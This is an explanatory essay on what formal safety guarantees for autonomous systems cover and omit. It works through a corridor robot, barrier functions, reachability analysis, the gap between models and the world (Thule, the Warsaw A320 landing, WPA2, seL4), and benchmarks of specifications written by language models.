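# Defining safety for autonomous systems: what a formal guarantee covers and what it leaves out

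## What a formal safety guarantee says

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a machine will never enter any state its designers have listed as harmful, as long as stated assumptions about the machine and its surroundings are true. In computer science, *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the term "safety property" for programs whose parts run at the same time. In control theory, the study of the feedback rules that steer machines, *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the subject to the 1940s, when Nagumo worked out the conditions under which a moving system cannot leave a given set of states. The paper attributes the current interest largely to autonomous machines, which have to work in surroundings that have not been mapped out beforehand. Some researchers now propose guarantees of the same form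 for general-purpose AI, replacing control theory's equations of motion with a "world model", a mathematical description of how the system and its surroundings evolve.

### The parts of a guarantee

Suppose a delivery robot drives along an office corridor, and its only rule is that it must never touch a wall. To keep the arithmetic short, assume it drives straight towards the wall at the far end.

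The robot's *state* is the list of variables that describe it and its surroundings at one moment, here the distance d to the end wall and the speed v. The *model of the dynamics* describes mathematically how the state changes. The distance shrinks at the rate v, the motor can raise the speed by at most 1 metre per second every second, and the brakes can lower it by the same amount. The *controller* is the rule that picks an action for each state, and this one decides at least every half second whether to accelerate or brake. The *environment assumptions* are what the proof takes as given about the world, in this case that the wall stays where it is, the floor has enough grip for full braking, and the distance sensor reads correctly. The *specification* is the corridor rule in mathematical form, d > 0 at all times, and the *proof* is the argument that the specification follows from the model,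 the controller and the assumptions.

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the model of any such system in one line:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

Here xₖ is the state at step k, uₖ is the controller's action, and wₖ is a disturbance, meaning any influence that the controller does not command, such as a wet patch on the floor. The function f gives the next state. With these parts in place, every formal safety guarantee has the same general form:

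*If the model and the assumptions hold, every behaviour of the system satisfies the specification.*

A formal safety guarantee covers every possible run of the modelled system from the permitted starting states. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), which presents machine-checked proofs for wheeled robots, expresses this as F → [α]G. F describes the permitted starting states, α is a program that contains the controller, the physics and any moving obstacles, and G is the specification. The square brackets mean "after every possible run". Where the designers do not know a value, such as an obstacle's speed, they leave it open in α within a stated bound, and the proof must hold for every value within that bound.

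### From the rule to a set of states

The *failure set* contains the states that the designers count as harm. For the corridor robot, these are the states with d ≤ 0. In *Safety with Agency* (2025), a study of AI assistance for racing drivers, the failure set contains the states in which the car is already outside the track boundaries or touching another vehicle.

The *constraint set* contains every state outside the failure set, here every state with d > 0. A system in the constraint set has not failed yet, but failure may already be unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but is going to crash. The same can happen to the corridor robot at lower speeds. With braking b of 1 metre per second squared,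 it needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, which is 2 metres at a speed of 2 metres per second. If it is 1 metre from the wall at that speed, it satisfies d > 0 but will hit the wall whatever the controller does.

So the proof needs a smaller set. The *safe set* is the set that the system is guaranteed not to leave. For this robot, it contains the states with d > v²/2b, where the distance to the wall exceeds the stopping distance. (Many papers instead call the constraint set the "safe set".) A set is *forward invariant* if a system that starts in it stays in it at all later times. To prove the rule, one shows that the safe set is forward invariant and lies inside the constraint set.

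Hobbs and colleagues stress that forward invariance is a property of the machine together with its controller. If the same robot has a gentler controller that never brakes harder than half a metre per second squared, its stopping distance from 2 metres per second doubles to 4 metres. A robot that starts 3 metres from the wall at that speed is inside the old set but still hits the wall. Control invariance is the separate property that *some* controller could keep the machine inside a given set.

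The proof for the corridor robot is short enough to give in full. Let m = d − v²/2b, the distance the robot has to spare. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so m stays as it was. At a standstill nothing changes at all. Only acceleration uses m up, and over one interval between decisions it uses at most

(A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

where A is the largest acceleration and ε is the longest time between decisions. The controller therefore accelerates only when m is larger than this amount, and otherwise brakes or stays put. At 1 metre per second, with the robot's values (A and b both 1, ε half a second), the amount is 1.25 metres. Adding the half metre that the robot needs to stop, the controller may accelerate only if the wall is more than 1.75 metres away. Whichever action it takes, m is still positive at the next decision, hence also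 at the one after, and so on without end. And as long as m is positive, so is d.

Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover to prove the same condition for robots that drive along curves, which takes much more work. This form of proof goes back to Lamport, who showed that a program starts in a legitimate state and that every step from a legitimate state leads to another legitimate state. Control theorists call quantities like m, which stay non-negative inside the safe set, barrier functions.

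Suppose the robot, while making deliveries, stops just short of the fire exit in the end wall and waits there for its next order, so that nobody can open the door. On another trip, its wheel catches a child's trailing scarf. The guarantee holds throughout, since the robot touches no wall. The designers could have prevented the blocked exit with one more line in the specification, because the state includes where the robot stops. No extra line about d and v could have prevented the accident with the scarf, because d and v are the same whether or not a scarf is on the floor.

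### Proofs, tests and probabilities

A test records what a system does in one situation. Lamport turned to proofs because programs that run side by side can interleave their steps in far too many orders for anyone to test. Physical robots are even harder to test exhaustively, because distances and speeds vary continuously. Mitsch and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that tests can reveal faults but cannot show that there are none. They keep the maximum speed, braking power and reaction time as symbols in their proofs, so that a single proof covers every combination of values.

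Testing has one advantage over proof, because engineers can run the real robot on the real floor, while a proof applies to equations that model them. Mitsch and colleagues therefore claim that collisions can never occur "as long as the robot fits to the model", and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee is invalid once the real system departs significantly from the model behind it.

The corridor proof shows that contact with the wall is impossible if the assumptions are true. Schoellig and colleagues separate *robust* guarantees, which cover every disturbance up to a stated bound, from *stochastic* ones, which concern the probability of staying in the safe set. Suppose the grip of the corridor floor varies from day to day. If the building's managers can guarantee a minimum grip, the designers can use it to set b and the proof still holds, though braking must start earlier. If the managers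 have only a statistical distribution with no firm minimum, the designers may have to settle for something like a 99.9 per cent chance that a trip ends without contact, which at 200 trips a day still allows an average of one contact every five days.

Commercial aviation uses much smaller probabilities. According to Hobbs and colleagues, developers must show that the safety constraints hold for any failure more likely than "extremely improbable", which means a probability of 10⁻⁹, or about one in a billion flight hours. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, often set a looser requirement by capping the expected total penalty for violations. Schoellig and colleagues point out that this replaces strict invariance with a guarantee about averages. A robot could satisfy such a cap and still occasionally hit the wall.

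### Safety and liveness

"Never touch a wall" is a safety property in a technical sense that has little to do with danger. Lamport used "safety property" for a statement that something will not happen, and "liveness property" for a statement that something must happen, such as "the robot eventually delivers the parcel." He later described safety as what a program may do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

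If the robot violates a safety property, it does so at a definite moment, and a log up to that moment is enough to prove the violation. No finite log can prove that the robot violated a liveness property, such as the requirement that it eventually deliver the parcel, because it might still deliver the parcel later. A safety proof uses an invariant, such as m > 0 above, whereas a liveness proof typically shows that some quantity, such as the number of doors still to pass, keeps decreasing and cannot do so forever.

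A robot that never moves will never touch a wall, but it can still break safety rules that set a time limit. "The robot delivers within ten minutes" looks like a liveness property, but it is a safety property because there is an exact moment at which the robot has broken it. "Never stand in front of the fire exit for more than a minute" is another safety rule that a motionless robot can break. The software newsletter Computer Things therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that a system which just sits there satisfies all safety properties. Still, a machine can satisfy rules against contact with stationary things and be of no use to anyone, so Mitsch and colleagues added liveness proofs, which show under what conditions their robots can still reach a goal and get through an intersection. Ames and colleagues argue that control theory has historically given far more attention to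 stability, the tendency of a system to settle at a chosen point, than to safety. They count stability as a liveness property.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish between verification, which determines whether a system meets its requirements, and validation, which assesses whether it meets its users' needs. Hobbs and colleagues phrase these as "Did we build the system right?" and "Did we build the right system?" They add model validation, which evaluates how well a model represents reality. The corridor proof is verification, and a braking trial on the actual floor would be model validation. The scarf and the fire exit are matters for validation proper, and a more rigorous proof would not have revealed either.

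*Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning in software, treats safety as a property of the whole system in its environment. It distinguishes safety from reliability, which is whether components perform as specified. In an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, thicker walls make a gas tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A tank with thinner walls and a relief valve can be safer. Similarly, a proof makes the corridor robot extremely reliable at avoiding the walls but does not protect the child.

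A person can walk into a parked robot, so no controller can guarantee that contact never happens. Designers therefore have to specify something weaker than "never hit anyone", and Mitsch and colleagues prove several versions. The last column below uses their formulas to give the distance that the corridor robot, moving at 1 metre per second, must exceed before it may accelerate. The calculations assume that people in the corridor move at 1.5 metres per second at most, react within one second and brake at 1.5 metres per second squared or more.

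| Version | What the robot guarantees | What the proof assumes about others | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | No contact with any stationary obstacle | They never move | 1.75 m |
| Passive safety | No contact while the robot is moving | A known top speed | 4.75 m |
| Passive friendly safety | Passive safety, and enough room for others to stop once the robot has stopped | Also a known minimum braking power and maximum reaction time | 7 m |

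Each version has its proof, and a robot that satisfies any of them is "provably safe". Yet a robot with passive safety may stop in front of someone who has no room to avoid it; Mitsch and colleagues write that it can "go kamikaze". They also prove a fourth version, passive orientation safety, in which the robot is responsible only for the part of its surroundings that its sensors cover, so whoever runs into it from behind is to blame. A theorem prover cannot settle which version suits a corridor with children in it, because the choice depends on blame and convenience as much as on motion. In a related point, *Safety with Agency* describes the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which designers claim that a system is safe, as a kind of social contract between the operator, the public and policymakers. It counts the failure set as a core component of that domain.

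Designers can use proof to work out what follows from a given definition of safety before the robot leaves the workshop. To tell whether the definition is right, somebody has to observe the corridor and the people who use it.

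## Why a proof is no stronger than its premises

Even if a theorem prover has checked every line of the corridor robot's proof, the proof alone is not enough for the building's managers to know whether the robot in their corridor will hit the wall. They need a five-step argument to get from the proof to that answer.

1. The proof shows that a description of the robot satisfies a specification, and the designers wrote both in the terms of a model.
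2. The model is not the corridor, and the specification is not what the managers want.
3. Nothing in the proof shows that the model fits the corridor, or that the specification fits what the managers want.
4. A conclusion about the real robot requires both.
5. The proof therefore supports that conclusion only as well as other evidence supports the two fits.

Step 5 limits what the managers may conclude. Suppose the engineers are 99 per cent sure that the brakes reach full strength on this floor, 98 per cent sure that the distance sensor reads correctly, and certain of everything else. Both assumptions then hold with a probability of at least 97 per cent, so the managers can be at least 97 per cent confident that the robot will never touch the wall. The true figure may be higher, because the robot sometimes has enough room to stop even on a slippery patch. To raise the 97 per cent, the engineers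 have to test the floor and the sensor rather than check the proof again.

### Smith and the moon

Brian Cantwell Smith, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, made most of this argument to a congress of physicians campaigning against nuclear war. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had detected its own signals reflected off the moon, which had risen. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the report, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York.

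Nobody had proved that system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would have made no difference. The designers had not thought of the moon, so their model did not contain it, and a specification written in the model's terms could not include it. Smith does not think they were careless, because anyone who builds a model has to leave things out to keep it simple enough to use. But the machine acts in the real world, which includes everything the model omits. Some traffic lights, for instance, change when detectors under the street register metal, and bicycles contain too little iron to trigger them.

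Smith argued that a proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. He wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" and thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call it correctness. Logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to a model, but Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of how a model relates to the world.

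He applied the same criticism to simulation, since engineers build simulators from models too. He may have been too severe, because even a rough model can expose many bugs. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, cites a field test in which a robot showed 33 bugs, and researchers could reproduce all but one of them in a crude simulation. But those researchers knew which bugs they were looking for, unlike the designers of the warning system.

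Smith's other example shows how a specification can differ from what people want. Suppose a company orders refrigerators and tries to write a contract so precise that it will be happy with any product that meets the terms. The contract might fix the temperature at 3 to 6 degrees, the volume at half a cubic metre and the power at no more than 200 watts. A cold plastic bag could meet those terms, and so could a refrigerator that flings projectiles whenever someone opens the door. The contract would also exclude good refrigerators, because a customer could put a running toaster inside one and complain about the temperature. People who write contracts for each other rely on common sense to fill such gaps, but a theorem prover has no common sense to rely on.

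It may not be clear whose wishes count. Smith suggests that the public wants peace, and the President takes that to mean a strong defence. Several levels below the President, a technician has to write a program that distinguishes two volts from four volts on a particular wire. The technician could prove that program correct without anyone having examined the decisions that led from the public's wish to the technician's task.

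### The dispute over program verification

McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, dates Alan Turing's proof of a small program to 1948. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare called programming "an exact science" and held that one could in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of running it. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) objected that mathematicians come to trust a proof because other mathematicians read it, whereas almost nobody reads proofs about programs. They quoted the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who had asked how anyone could show that a precise definition of correctness matches the intuitive one.

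The philosopher James Fetzer went further in 1988. In *Program verification*, he argued that deduction can verify an algorithm, because an algorithm is a logical structure, but not a program, because a program causes things to happen in a physical machine. With the corridor robot, Fetzer would question whether the chip will carry out the braking rule as written, while Smith would question whether the floor has the grip that the model assumes.

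Fetzer's article drew furious letters, and the logician Jon Barwise tried to sort out the dispute for mathematicians in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He reports a reply by three verification researchers, Bevier, Young and another Smith, who held that a physical logic gate behaves so nearly like its mathematical counterpart that Fetzer's objection hardly matters in practice. They wrote that they aimed for accurate prediction, and that anyone who rejected mathematical models of real gates would have to reject physics too. John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom the journal's editor had asked for an assessment, thought that the verifiers had oversold their work and that Fetzer had mistaken a proof, which is evidence that a program will run correctly, for an explanation of why it does.

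Barwise thought both camps tended to confuse a mathematical model with the thing it models, which he called the Fallacy of Identification. He considered program verification a branch of applied mathematics, no more or less doubtful than the rest, and thought models of computers were better than most because people design computers and know how they work. He was much less comfortable with models of a computer's surroundings, which include its users. A good model of a user might have to include her beliefs about the program, her wishes and her skill with a mouse, and he thought the solar system was far easier to model.

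It seems right to separate Fetzer's doubt about chips, which is sound in principle but small in practice, from doubts about a machine's surroundings, which grow with the variety of places where it has to work. Fisher, Collins and colleagues advocate formal verification, but in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018) they hold that no finite model can describe the real world accurately, so any simplification engineers use in a proof is likely to be wrong somewhere.

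In a reader's letter, the mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that Barwise had dropped some words from Hoare's claim, which concerned the consequences of running a program "in any given environment". Barwise replied that "environment" can mean the machine's real surroundings or a mathematical model of them. In the first sense, Fetzer is right that nobody can prove a program correct. Such proofs are possible for a model, but they are useful only to the extent that the model matches the real surroundings.

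### Jackson's formula

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson turned this point into a working method. Zave describes their 1997 paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, as showing that the environment "is the only thing" that matters for requirements. Jackson's companion paper, *The meaning of requirements* (1997), separates three kinds of statement.

- R, the *requirement*, is a condition on the world that the customer wants the machine to bring about.
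- E, the *environment assertion*, describes what is true of the world whatever the machine does.
- S, the *machine specification*, describes what the machine must do at its interface, meaning the events and signals that it shares with the world.

The engineers have finished when they can show that

E, S ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S by logic alone. Jackson insists on this reading. An engineer who merely asserted "if E and S are true, then R is true" would be adding another claim about the world, one that nobody had written down as an assumption.

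For the corridor robot, R is the rule d > 0, which many papers on robot safety would call the specification. S is the rule that the controller accelerates only when the measured distance is large enough. E contains the rest, including the floor's grip and the premise that the sensor's reading equals the true distance.

Jackson's example is a lift. A sensor at each floor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor is switched off. Both facts belong to E. The specification S requires the machine to switch the motor off when the sensor comes on, so the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the mechanism wears until the car rises 12 inches after the motor is switched off, the car stops 3.75 inches above the floor and passengers trip, although the machine still does exactly what S requires.

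Writing the statements down separately can also show that no program can meet the requirement. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. In an ordinary lift, nothing at the interface distinguishes one passenger from another, so no specification S can satisfy this requirement R, and the customer needs different equipment.

E has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, which is hard to predict when people change their habits in response. Its terms must also refer clearly to things people can recognise. Jackson remarks that we may be unsure whether one car has hit another, but not whether a key on a keyboard was struck, because engineers built the keyboard to remove that doubt. A safety rule about "contact" or "pedestrians" relies on terms that, like "hit", can leave us unsure whether they apply.

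### The handbrake and the Warsaw landing

Machines often cannot sense the condition that matters, so their designers choose a signal that usually accompanies it. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde discusses a car that should release its handbrake when the driver wants to start. No sensor can detect that intention, so the designers use a rise in engine speed instead. But engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts, so a driver parked on a slope who only wants cool air would release the handbrake. Van Lamsweerde observes that a team working on handbrakes would have no obvious reason to study air conditioning, yet it belongs in E.

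An inference of this kind failed on 14 September 1993, when Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. An airliner slows down on the runway using reverse thrust from its engines and spoilers, which are wing panels that reduce lift. Deploying either in the air could cause a crash, so the software kept both locked until it detected signs of a landing. The logic for the spoilers, slightly simplified, fits Jackson's scheme as follows.

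| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| R | The spoilers can deploy when, and only when, the aircraft is on the runway |
| E | The aircraft is on the runway when, and only when, both main landing-gear legs carry weight or the wheels turn faster than 72 knots |
| S | The software unlocks the spoilers when, and only when, the sensors register that weight or that wheel speed |

If the sensors read correctly, R follows from E and S in a single step, and a theorem prover would accept it at once. (The rule for reverse thrust was stricter and accepted only the weight.)

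According to the Polish accident report, the crew had received a warning of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. They came in fast, with the aircraft banked to the right. The right-hand wheels touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway, and the left-hand wheels followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, so until then only one leg carried weight. The wheels already on the ground were aquaplaning, or sliding on a film of water, and did not spin up to 72 knots. The spoilers and reversers therefore came into use only when the left leg touched down, and the wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, began to work about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and struck an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

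Half of E, that an aircraft is on the ground whenever its sensors register weight on both legs or fast-turning wheels, was true throughout. The other half, that an aircraft on the ground always produces those readings, was false for nine seconds, which explains the delay without a coding error. The software therefore obeyed the rule against deploying the spoilers in flight but broke the part of R that lets pilots brake on the runway. The investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions after the wind-shear warning and listed the design of the braking logic as a contributing condition.

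### Failures outside the proof

Systems with real proofs have failed in similar ways. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems (programs that run across several networked computers) that had machine-checked proofs of correctness. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proven core to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found no bugs in the proven protocols.

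In the same year, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2, the standard that then protected most Wi-Fi networks. A phone and an access point running WPA2 exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved in 2005 that the key stays secret and that each party is who it claims to be. Vanhoef and Piessens replayed the third message, which made the phone reinstall the same key and reset a counter that must never repeat under one key. The repeated counter values let an attacker decrypt traffic. Both proven properties held during the attack, because the key never leaked. The model behind the proof did not include installing the key, so the proof could not cover installing it twice.

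The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, have been unusually open about such limits. In 2009 they proved that its C code does what an abstract specification describes, and they listed the parts the proof assumed to be correct, including the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the boot code and the hardware. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program for some processors, so the proof no longer assumes a correct compiler there, though it still assumes correct hardware. A company that wants to use the kernel can ask whether each assumption holds for its own device.

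Teams that build robots often have no such list, or even a specification. *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, 2021) draws on ten years of testing more than 25 autonomous systems, most of which came without a testable safety specification. One exception, an unmanned ground vehicle, had a concrete specification. The testers found 27 bugs in it, 22 of them only because they checked its safety rules as well as looking for software crashes.

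Even a speed limit is easy to get wrong. In ArduPilot, an open-source drone system, the speeds along two axes each stayed within the limit while the drone's actual speed exceeded it. With a limit of 5 metres per second, for example, moving at 4 forwards and 4 sideways gives an actual speed of about 5.7. Negative speed commands caused violations in several systems, and Zizyte and colleagues suspect that the programmers had written the check naively. A program that checks only whether a number is below the limit would accept minus 20, which is a speed of 20 in the opposite direction.

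### Objections

People who accept in general that a model is not the world still overlook it in particular cases, as the designers at Thule did. Many engineers would call the point trivial, and Barwise more or less agrees, because it applies to every use of applied mathematics. Jackson's formula helps by turning this general caution into a list of separate statements that somebody can check. In a 2020 column quoted on a blog by egdaylight, Nancy Leveson argued that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. That is an expert's judgement and not a count, but if it is even roughly right, most of the danger is in what a proof takes as given.

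Proofs are still valuable. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the three verified systems they studied, and distributed protocols are hard to get right by testing. Smith, though he scorns the word "correctness", calls such proofs very useful because programmers who attempt one have to spell out their model and often discover mistakes on the way. Luckcuck notes that in a survey of industrial projects, the formal technique engineers used most often was writing the requirements in a formal language. Much of the benefit may come from that step, before anyone attempts a proof.

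A stronger defence of proof is that it leaves people with less to check. A committee can examine one page of rules much more closely than a million lines of code. Smith doubted that specifications would stay so short. In his experience they were long and complicated and had as many bugs as programs. Where a specification is short, some of the difficulty may lie in the assumptions instead. "Never touch a wall" is a short rule, but the corridor proof also needs assumptions about grip, braking and sensors. Even so, a page of rules and a page of assumptions are far easier to examine than the whole system, provided that people know how to examine them, which often takes more than careful reading.

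### Checking a written specification

Smith gives a one-line specification that looks complete but allows answers its author didn't intend. The program should split a whole number C into two factors, so the author writes: given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C. The author proves that the program satisfies this specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14, which the specification allows. Smith's revised version excludes 1 but still allows −1 and −14.

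A *counterexample search* could have exposed both mistakes before anyone wrote the program. The engineer uses a tool to find results that satisfy the specification, then looks for any that nobody would want. The table lists what this search would find for 14 and for the prime 13. The last row shows the repair most people would try next.

| Specification | Results allowed for 14 | Results allowed for 13 |
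|---|---|---|
| A × B = C | 8, including 1 × 14 | 4, including 1 × 13 |
| Also, neither A nor B is 1 | 6, including −1 × −14 | 2, both negative |
| Also, A and B are both greater than 1 | 2 × 7 and 7 × 2 | None |

The final version allows exactly the right answers for 14 and none for 13. No program can satisfy it for a prime number, so the author must also restrict C to numbers that have such factors, which adds an assumption about the input.

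A *vacuity check* looks for rules that pass because they never apply. Suppose the designers of the corridor robot add the rule "whenever a person is within two metres, the robot moves slower than 0.3 metres per second". If their model of the corridor contains no people, the proof succeeds whatever the controller does. To detect this, they replace the speed requirement with something impossible, such as "the robot is in two places at once". If the proof still succeeds, no person ever comes within two metres of the robot in the model. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in 1997 that about a fifth of the rules typically passed vacuously when they first checked a new hardware design, and that every such pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

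Contradictory assumptions have the same effect on a larger scale, because any statement follows from a contradiction. If one engineer assumes the floor always allows braking at 1 metre per second squared and another assumes it never allows more than half of that, they can prove both that the robot will hit the wall and that it won't. They can guard against this by using the tool to find at least one run in which every assumption is true.

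The extreme case is a specification that excludes nothing. *Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019), a message to a system-safety mailing list, uses this case against the claim that verifying a real program is impossible. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", one step of logic proves that any program satisfies it. This refutes Fetzer's most sweeping sentence, but the proof would be of no use to anyone.

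*Mutation* means deliberately changing a program or its specification to see whether the proof still goes through. An engineer could change the factoring program so that it always returns 1 and C without searching. The changed program still satisfies Smith's first specification, so that specification is too weak. The engineer could instead change the specification. If the corridor rule required the robot to stay more than 20 centimetres from the wall (d > 0.2), the proof would fail, because the controller can bring the robot to rest less than a centimetre away. This would show the designers that their original proof does not rule out the robot parking against the fire exit.

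These checks apply only to what somebody has already written down. In Smith's example, a search over radar returns from missiles and aircraft could have run for years without producing a return from the moon.

### Specifications written by language models

Translating a requirement from ordinary language into logic is slow, and Barwise warned that errors often enter at this step. Luckcuck describes FRET, a tool meant to make this easier. Engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English, and FRET converts them into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. With a language model, engineers can start from ordinary English.

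Two benchmarks from 2025 test how well this works. Both use Lean, a language for writing a program, its specification and a proof that the two agree. VERINA, by Zhe Ye and colleagues, contains 189 programming tasks and scores each part separately. It counts a model's specification as correct if it allows exactly the same results as a reference specification that people have checked. The best general-purpose model tested met this standard on about half of the tasks and produced a valid proof at the first attempt on fewer than one in twenty.

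CLEVER, by Amitayush Thakur and colleagues, is stricter. For each of its 161 tasks, the model has to write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference, then write a program and prove it correct. No model completed all these steps on more than one task. Both sets of scores come from mid-2025 models and are a poor guide to what later ones can do.

The benchmarks' scoring method will matter for longer. Each benchmark needs a reference specification that people already trust, and an engineer who asks a model to write a specification usually does not have one. Better proof-writing does not supply one, and it may even hide a mistake if the same model writes both the specification and the program. For example, a model that takes "factor this number" to mean "find any two numbers whose product is C" could write Smith's first specification, a program that returns 1 and 14 when given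 14, and a correct proof that the program meets the specification. The engineer could find the mistake by running the program on 14 or by asking which other answers the specification allows.

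## From forbidden states to a set the system can stay in

The rule "never hit the wall" defines the forbidden states, but a controller also has to identify the states from which it can still avoid them. Suppose a car is 40 metres from a wall and driving towards it at 20 metres per second. If its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second squared, it needs 33.3 metres to stop and has 6.7 metres to spare. If they can slow it by only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 66.7 metres, so even if the controller brakes fully at once, the car will hit the wall at about 12.6 metres per second, or 45 kilometres an hour.

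Write d for the distance, v for the speed and b for the hardest braking. The constraint set is d ≥ 0, which lets this car come to rest with its bumper against the wall. The car is in that set whichever brakes it has, because b does not appear in it. The set that the car can stay in is

d ≥ v²/(2b)

and the car is in this one only if it has the stronger brakes.

Now suppose one team of engineers assumes b = 6, which it measured on a dry road, and another assumes b = 3 to allow for rain. Each team proves that a car which starts in that team's set and brakes in time never hits the wall. Both proofs are valid, and they differ only in the value of b. On a wet road, however, the first team's car hits the wall if it starts from 40 metres away.

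### The largest set the car can stay in

A set is *control-invariant* if, from every state in it, some permitted sequence of actions keeps the system in the set for ever. Constraint sets are usually not control-invariant. *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) points out that they come from the requirements of the task, which may exceed what the machine's brakes or thrusters can deliver.

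Control-invariant sets are easy to find if they don't have to be useful. The states in which a car is parked form one, since a parked car can stay parked. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* that engineers usually know such sets of resting states, but that controllers built on them make a robot slow, because the robot must always be able to stop within the short time its controller plans ahead.

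The union of two control-invariant sets is also control-invariant, because from each state the controller can use the actions that keep the system in whichever set contains that state. The union of all control-invariant sets inside the constraint set is therefore the largest such set, called the *viability kernel*. For the car, this is d ≥ v²/(2b). Full braking keeps the car inside it, as it did for the corridor robot, and from any state outside it even full braking cannot stop the car in time.

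Few machines have a kernel that can be written as a one-line formula. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small car on a race track as its running example. The car's state has five variables, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. The constraint set keeps the car on the track and its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second, so stopping also counts as a failure. A state belongs to the kernel only if the car can keep taking the bends for ever from that state, and calculating a stopping distance cannot show whether it can.

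### Reachability as a game against the disturbance

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the kernel numerically. It starts from a function l(x) that measures how far the state x is from the failure set and is negative inside it. The value V(x) is the highest minimum of l that the controller can achieve over all future time, starting from x. The kernel is the set of states where V is at least zero. For the car, l is d. The best policy is full braking, so V is the distance left when the car stops, d − v²/(2b). From 40 metres, V is 6.7 metres with the strong brakes and −26.7 metres with the weak ones.

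Real machines also face disturbances, which the method treats as the moves of an opponent. The controller picks actions to maximize the lowest l, while the opponent picks disturbances to minimize it. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes a version in which the opponent can react to what the controller has done so far but cannot foresee what it will do.

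Suppose something, such as a downhill slope, can push the car towards the wall with up to w metres per second squared. In the worst case it pushes as hard as possible the whole time the car is braking, which leaves b − w of the braking, and the safe set becomes d ≥ v²/(2(b − w)). With b = 6 and w = 3, the car again needs 66.7 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Because the guarantee is robust and not stochastic, the set shrinks by the same amount whether such a push occurs every morning or once in ten years.

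To compute V, a program lays a grid over the states and sets V equal to l at every point. It then updates each point by looking one time step ahead:

V(x) ← min( l(x), maxᵤ min_w V(x′) )

Here x′ is the state that follows x when the controller chooses u and the opponent chooses w. After one pass V accounts for the next step, and after two passes it accounts for the next two. The program repeats this until V stops changing. *Timely Activation* notes that the set of unsafe states typically stops growing after some time. A car travelling at 20 metres per second with b = 6 stops in 3.3 seconds, so looking further ahead finds no new danger at that speed.

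The grid quickly becomes too large as variables are added. With 31 points for each variable, two variables require 961 points, four require about 920,000, and the race car's five require nearly 29 million. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved a pursuit game with four variables on such a grid in 16 milliseconds on a single graphics card, which is fast enough to recompute the set while a robot is moving. But a robot arm typically has about 12 state variables, and a 12-variable problem would take more than 400 years at the same speed per grid point.

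Engineers have traditionally computed the set once, over minutes or hours, and stored it for the controller to look up. Weekly and Bayen object that when the set is outdated, so is the guarantee. If the first team's car carries a table computed for b = 6 and rain then changes b, the table still lists 40 metres as safe. Recomputing the set helps only if something on board detects the change.

### Barrier functions

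Designers who can guess a barrier function h for the set can avoid the grid. They only have to check that the controller can always keep h from falling below zero. For the car, as for the corridor robot, the natural guess is the distance to spare, h = d − v²/(2b).

Let u be the braking that the controller applies, with negative values for acceleration. The distance falls at the rate v and the speed at the rate u, so h changes at the rate

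ḣ = −v + (v/b)u = v(u/b − 1)

Nagumo's condition applies only at the edge of the set, where h = 0, and requires that some permitted action make ḣ at least zero. A moving car at the edge can meet this condition only by braking fully (u = b). Since full braking is available, the set is control-invariant.

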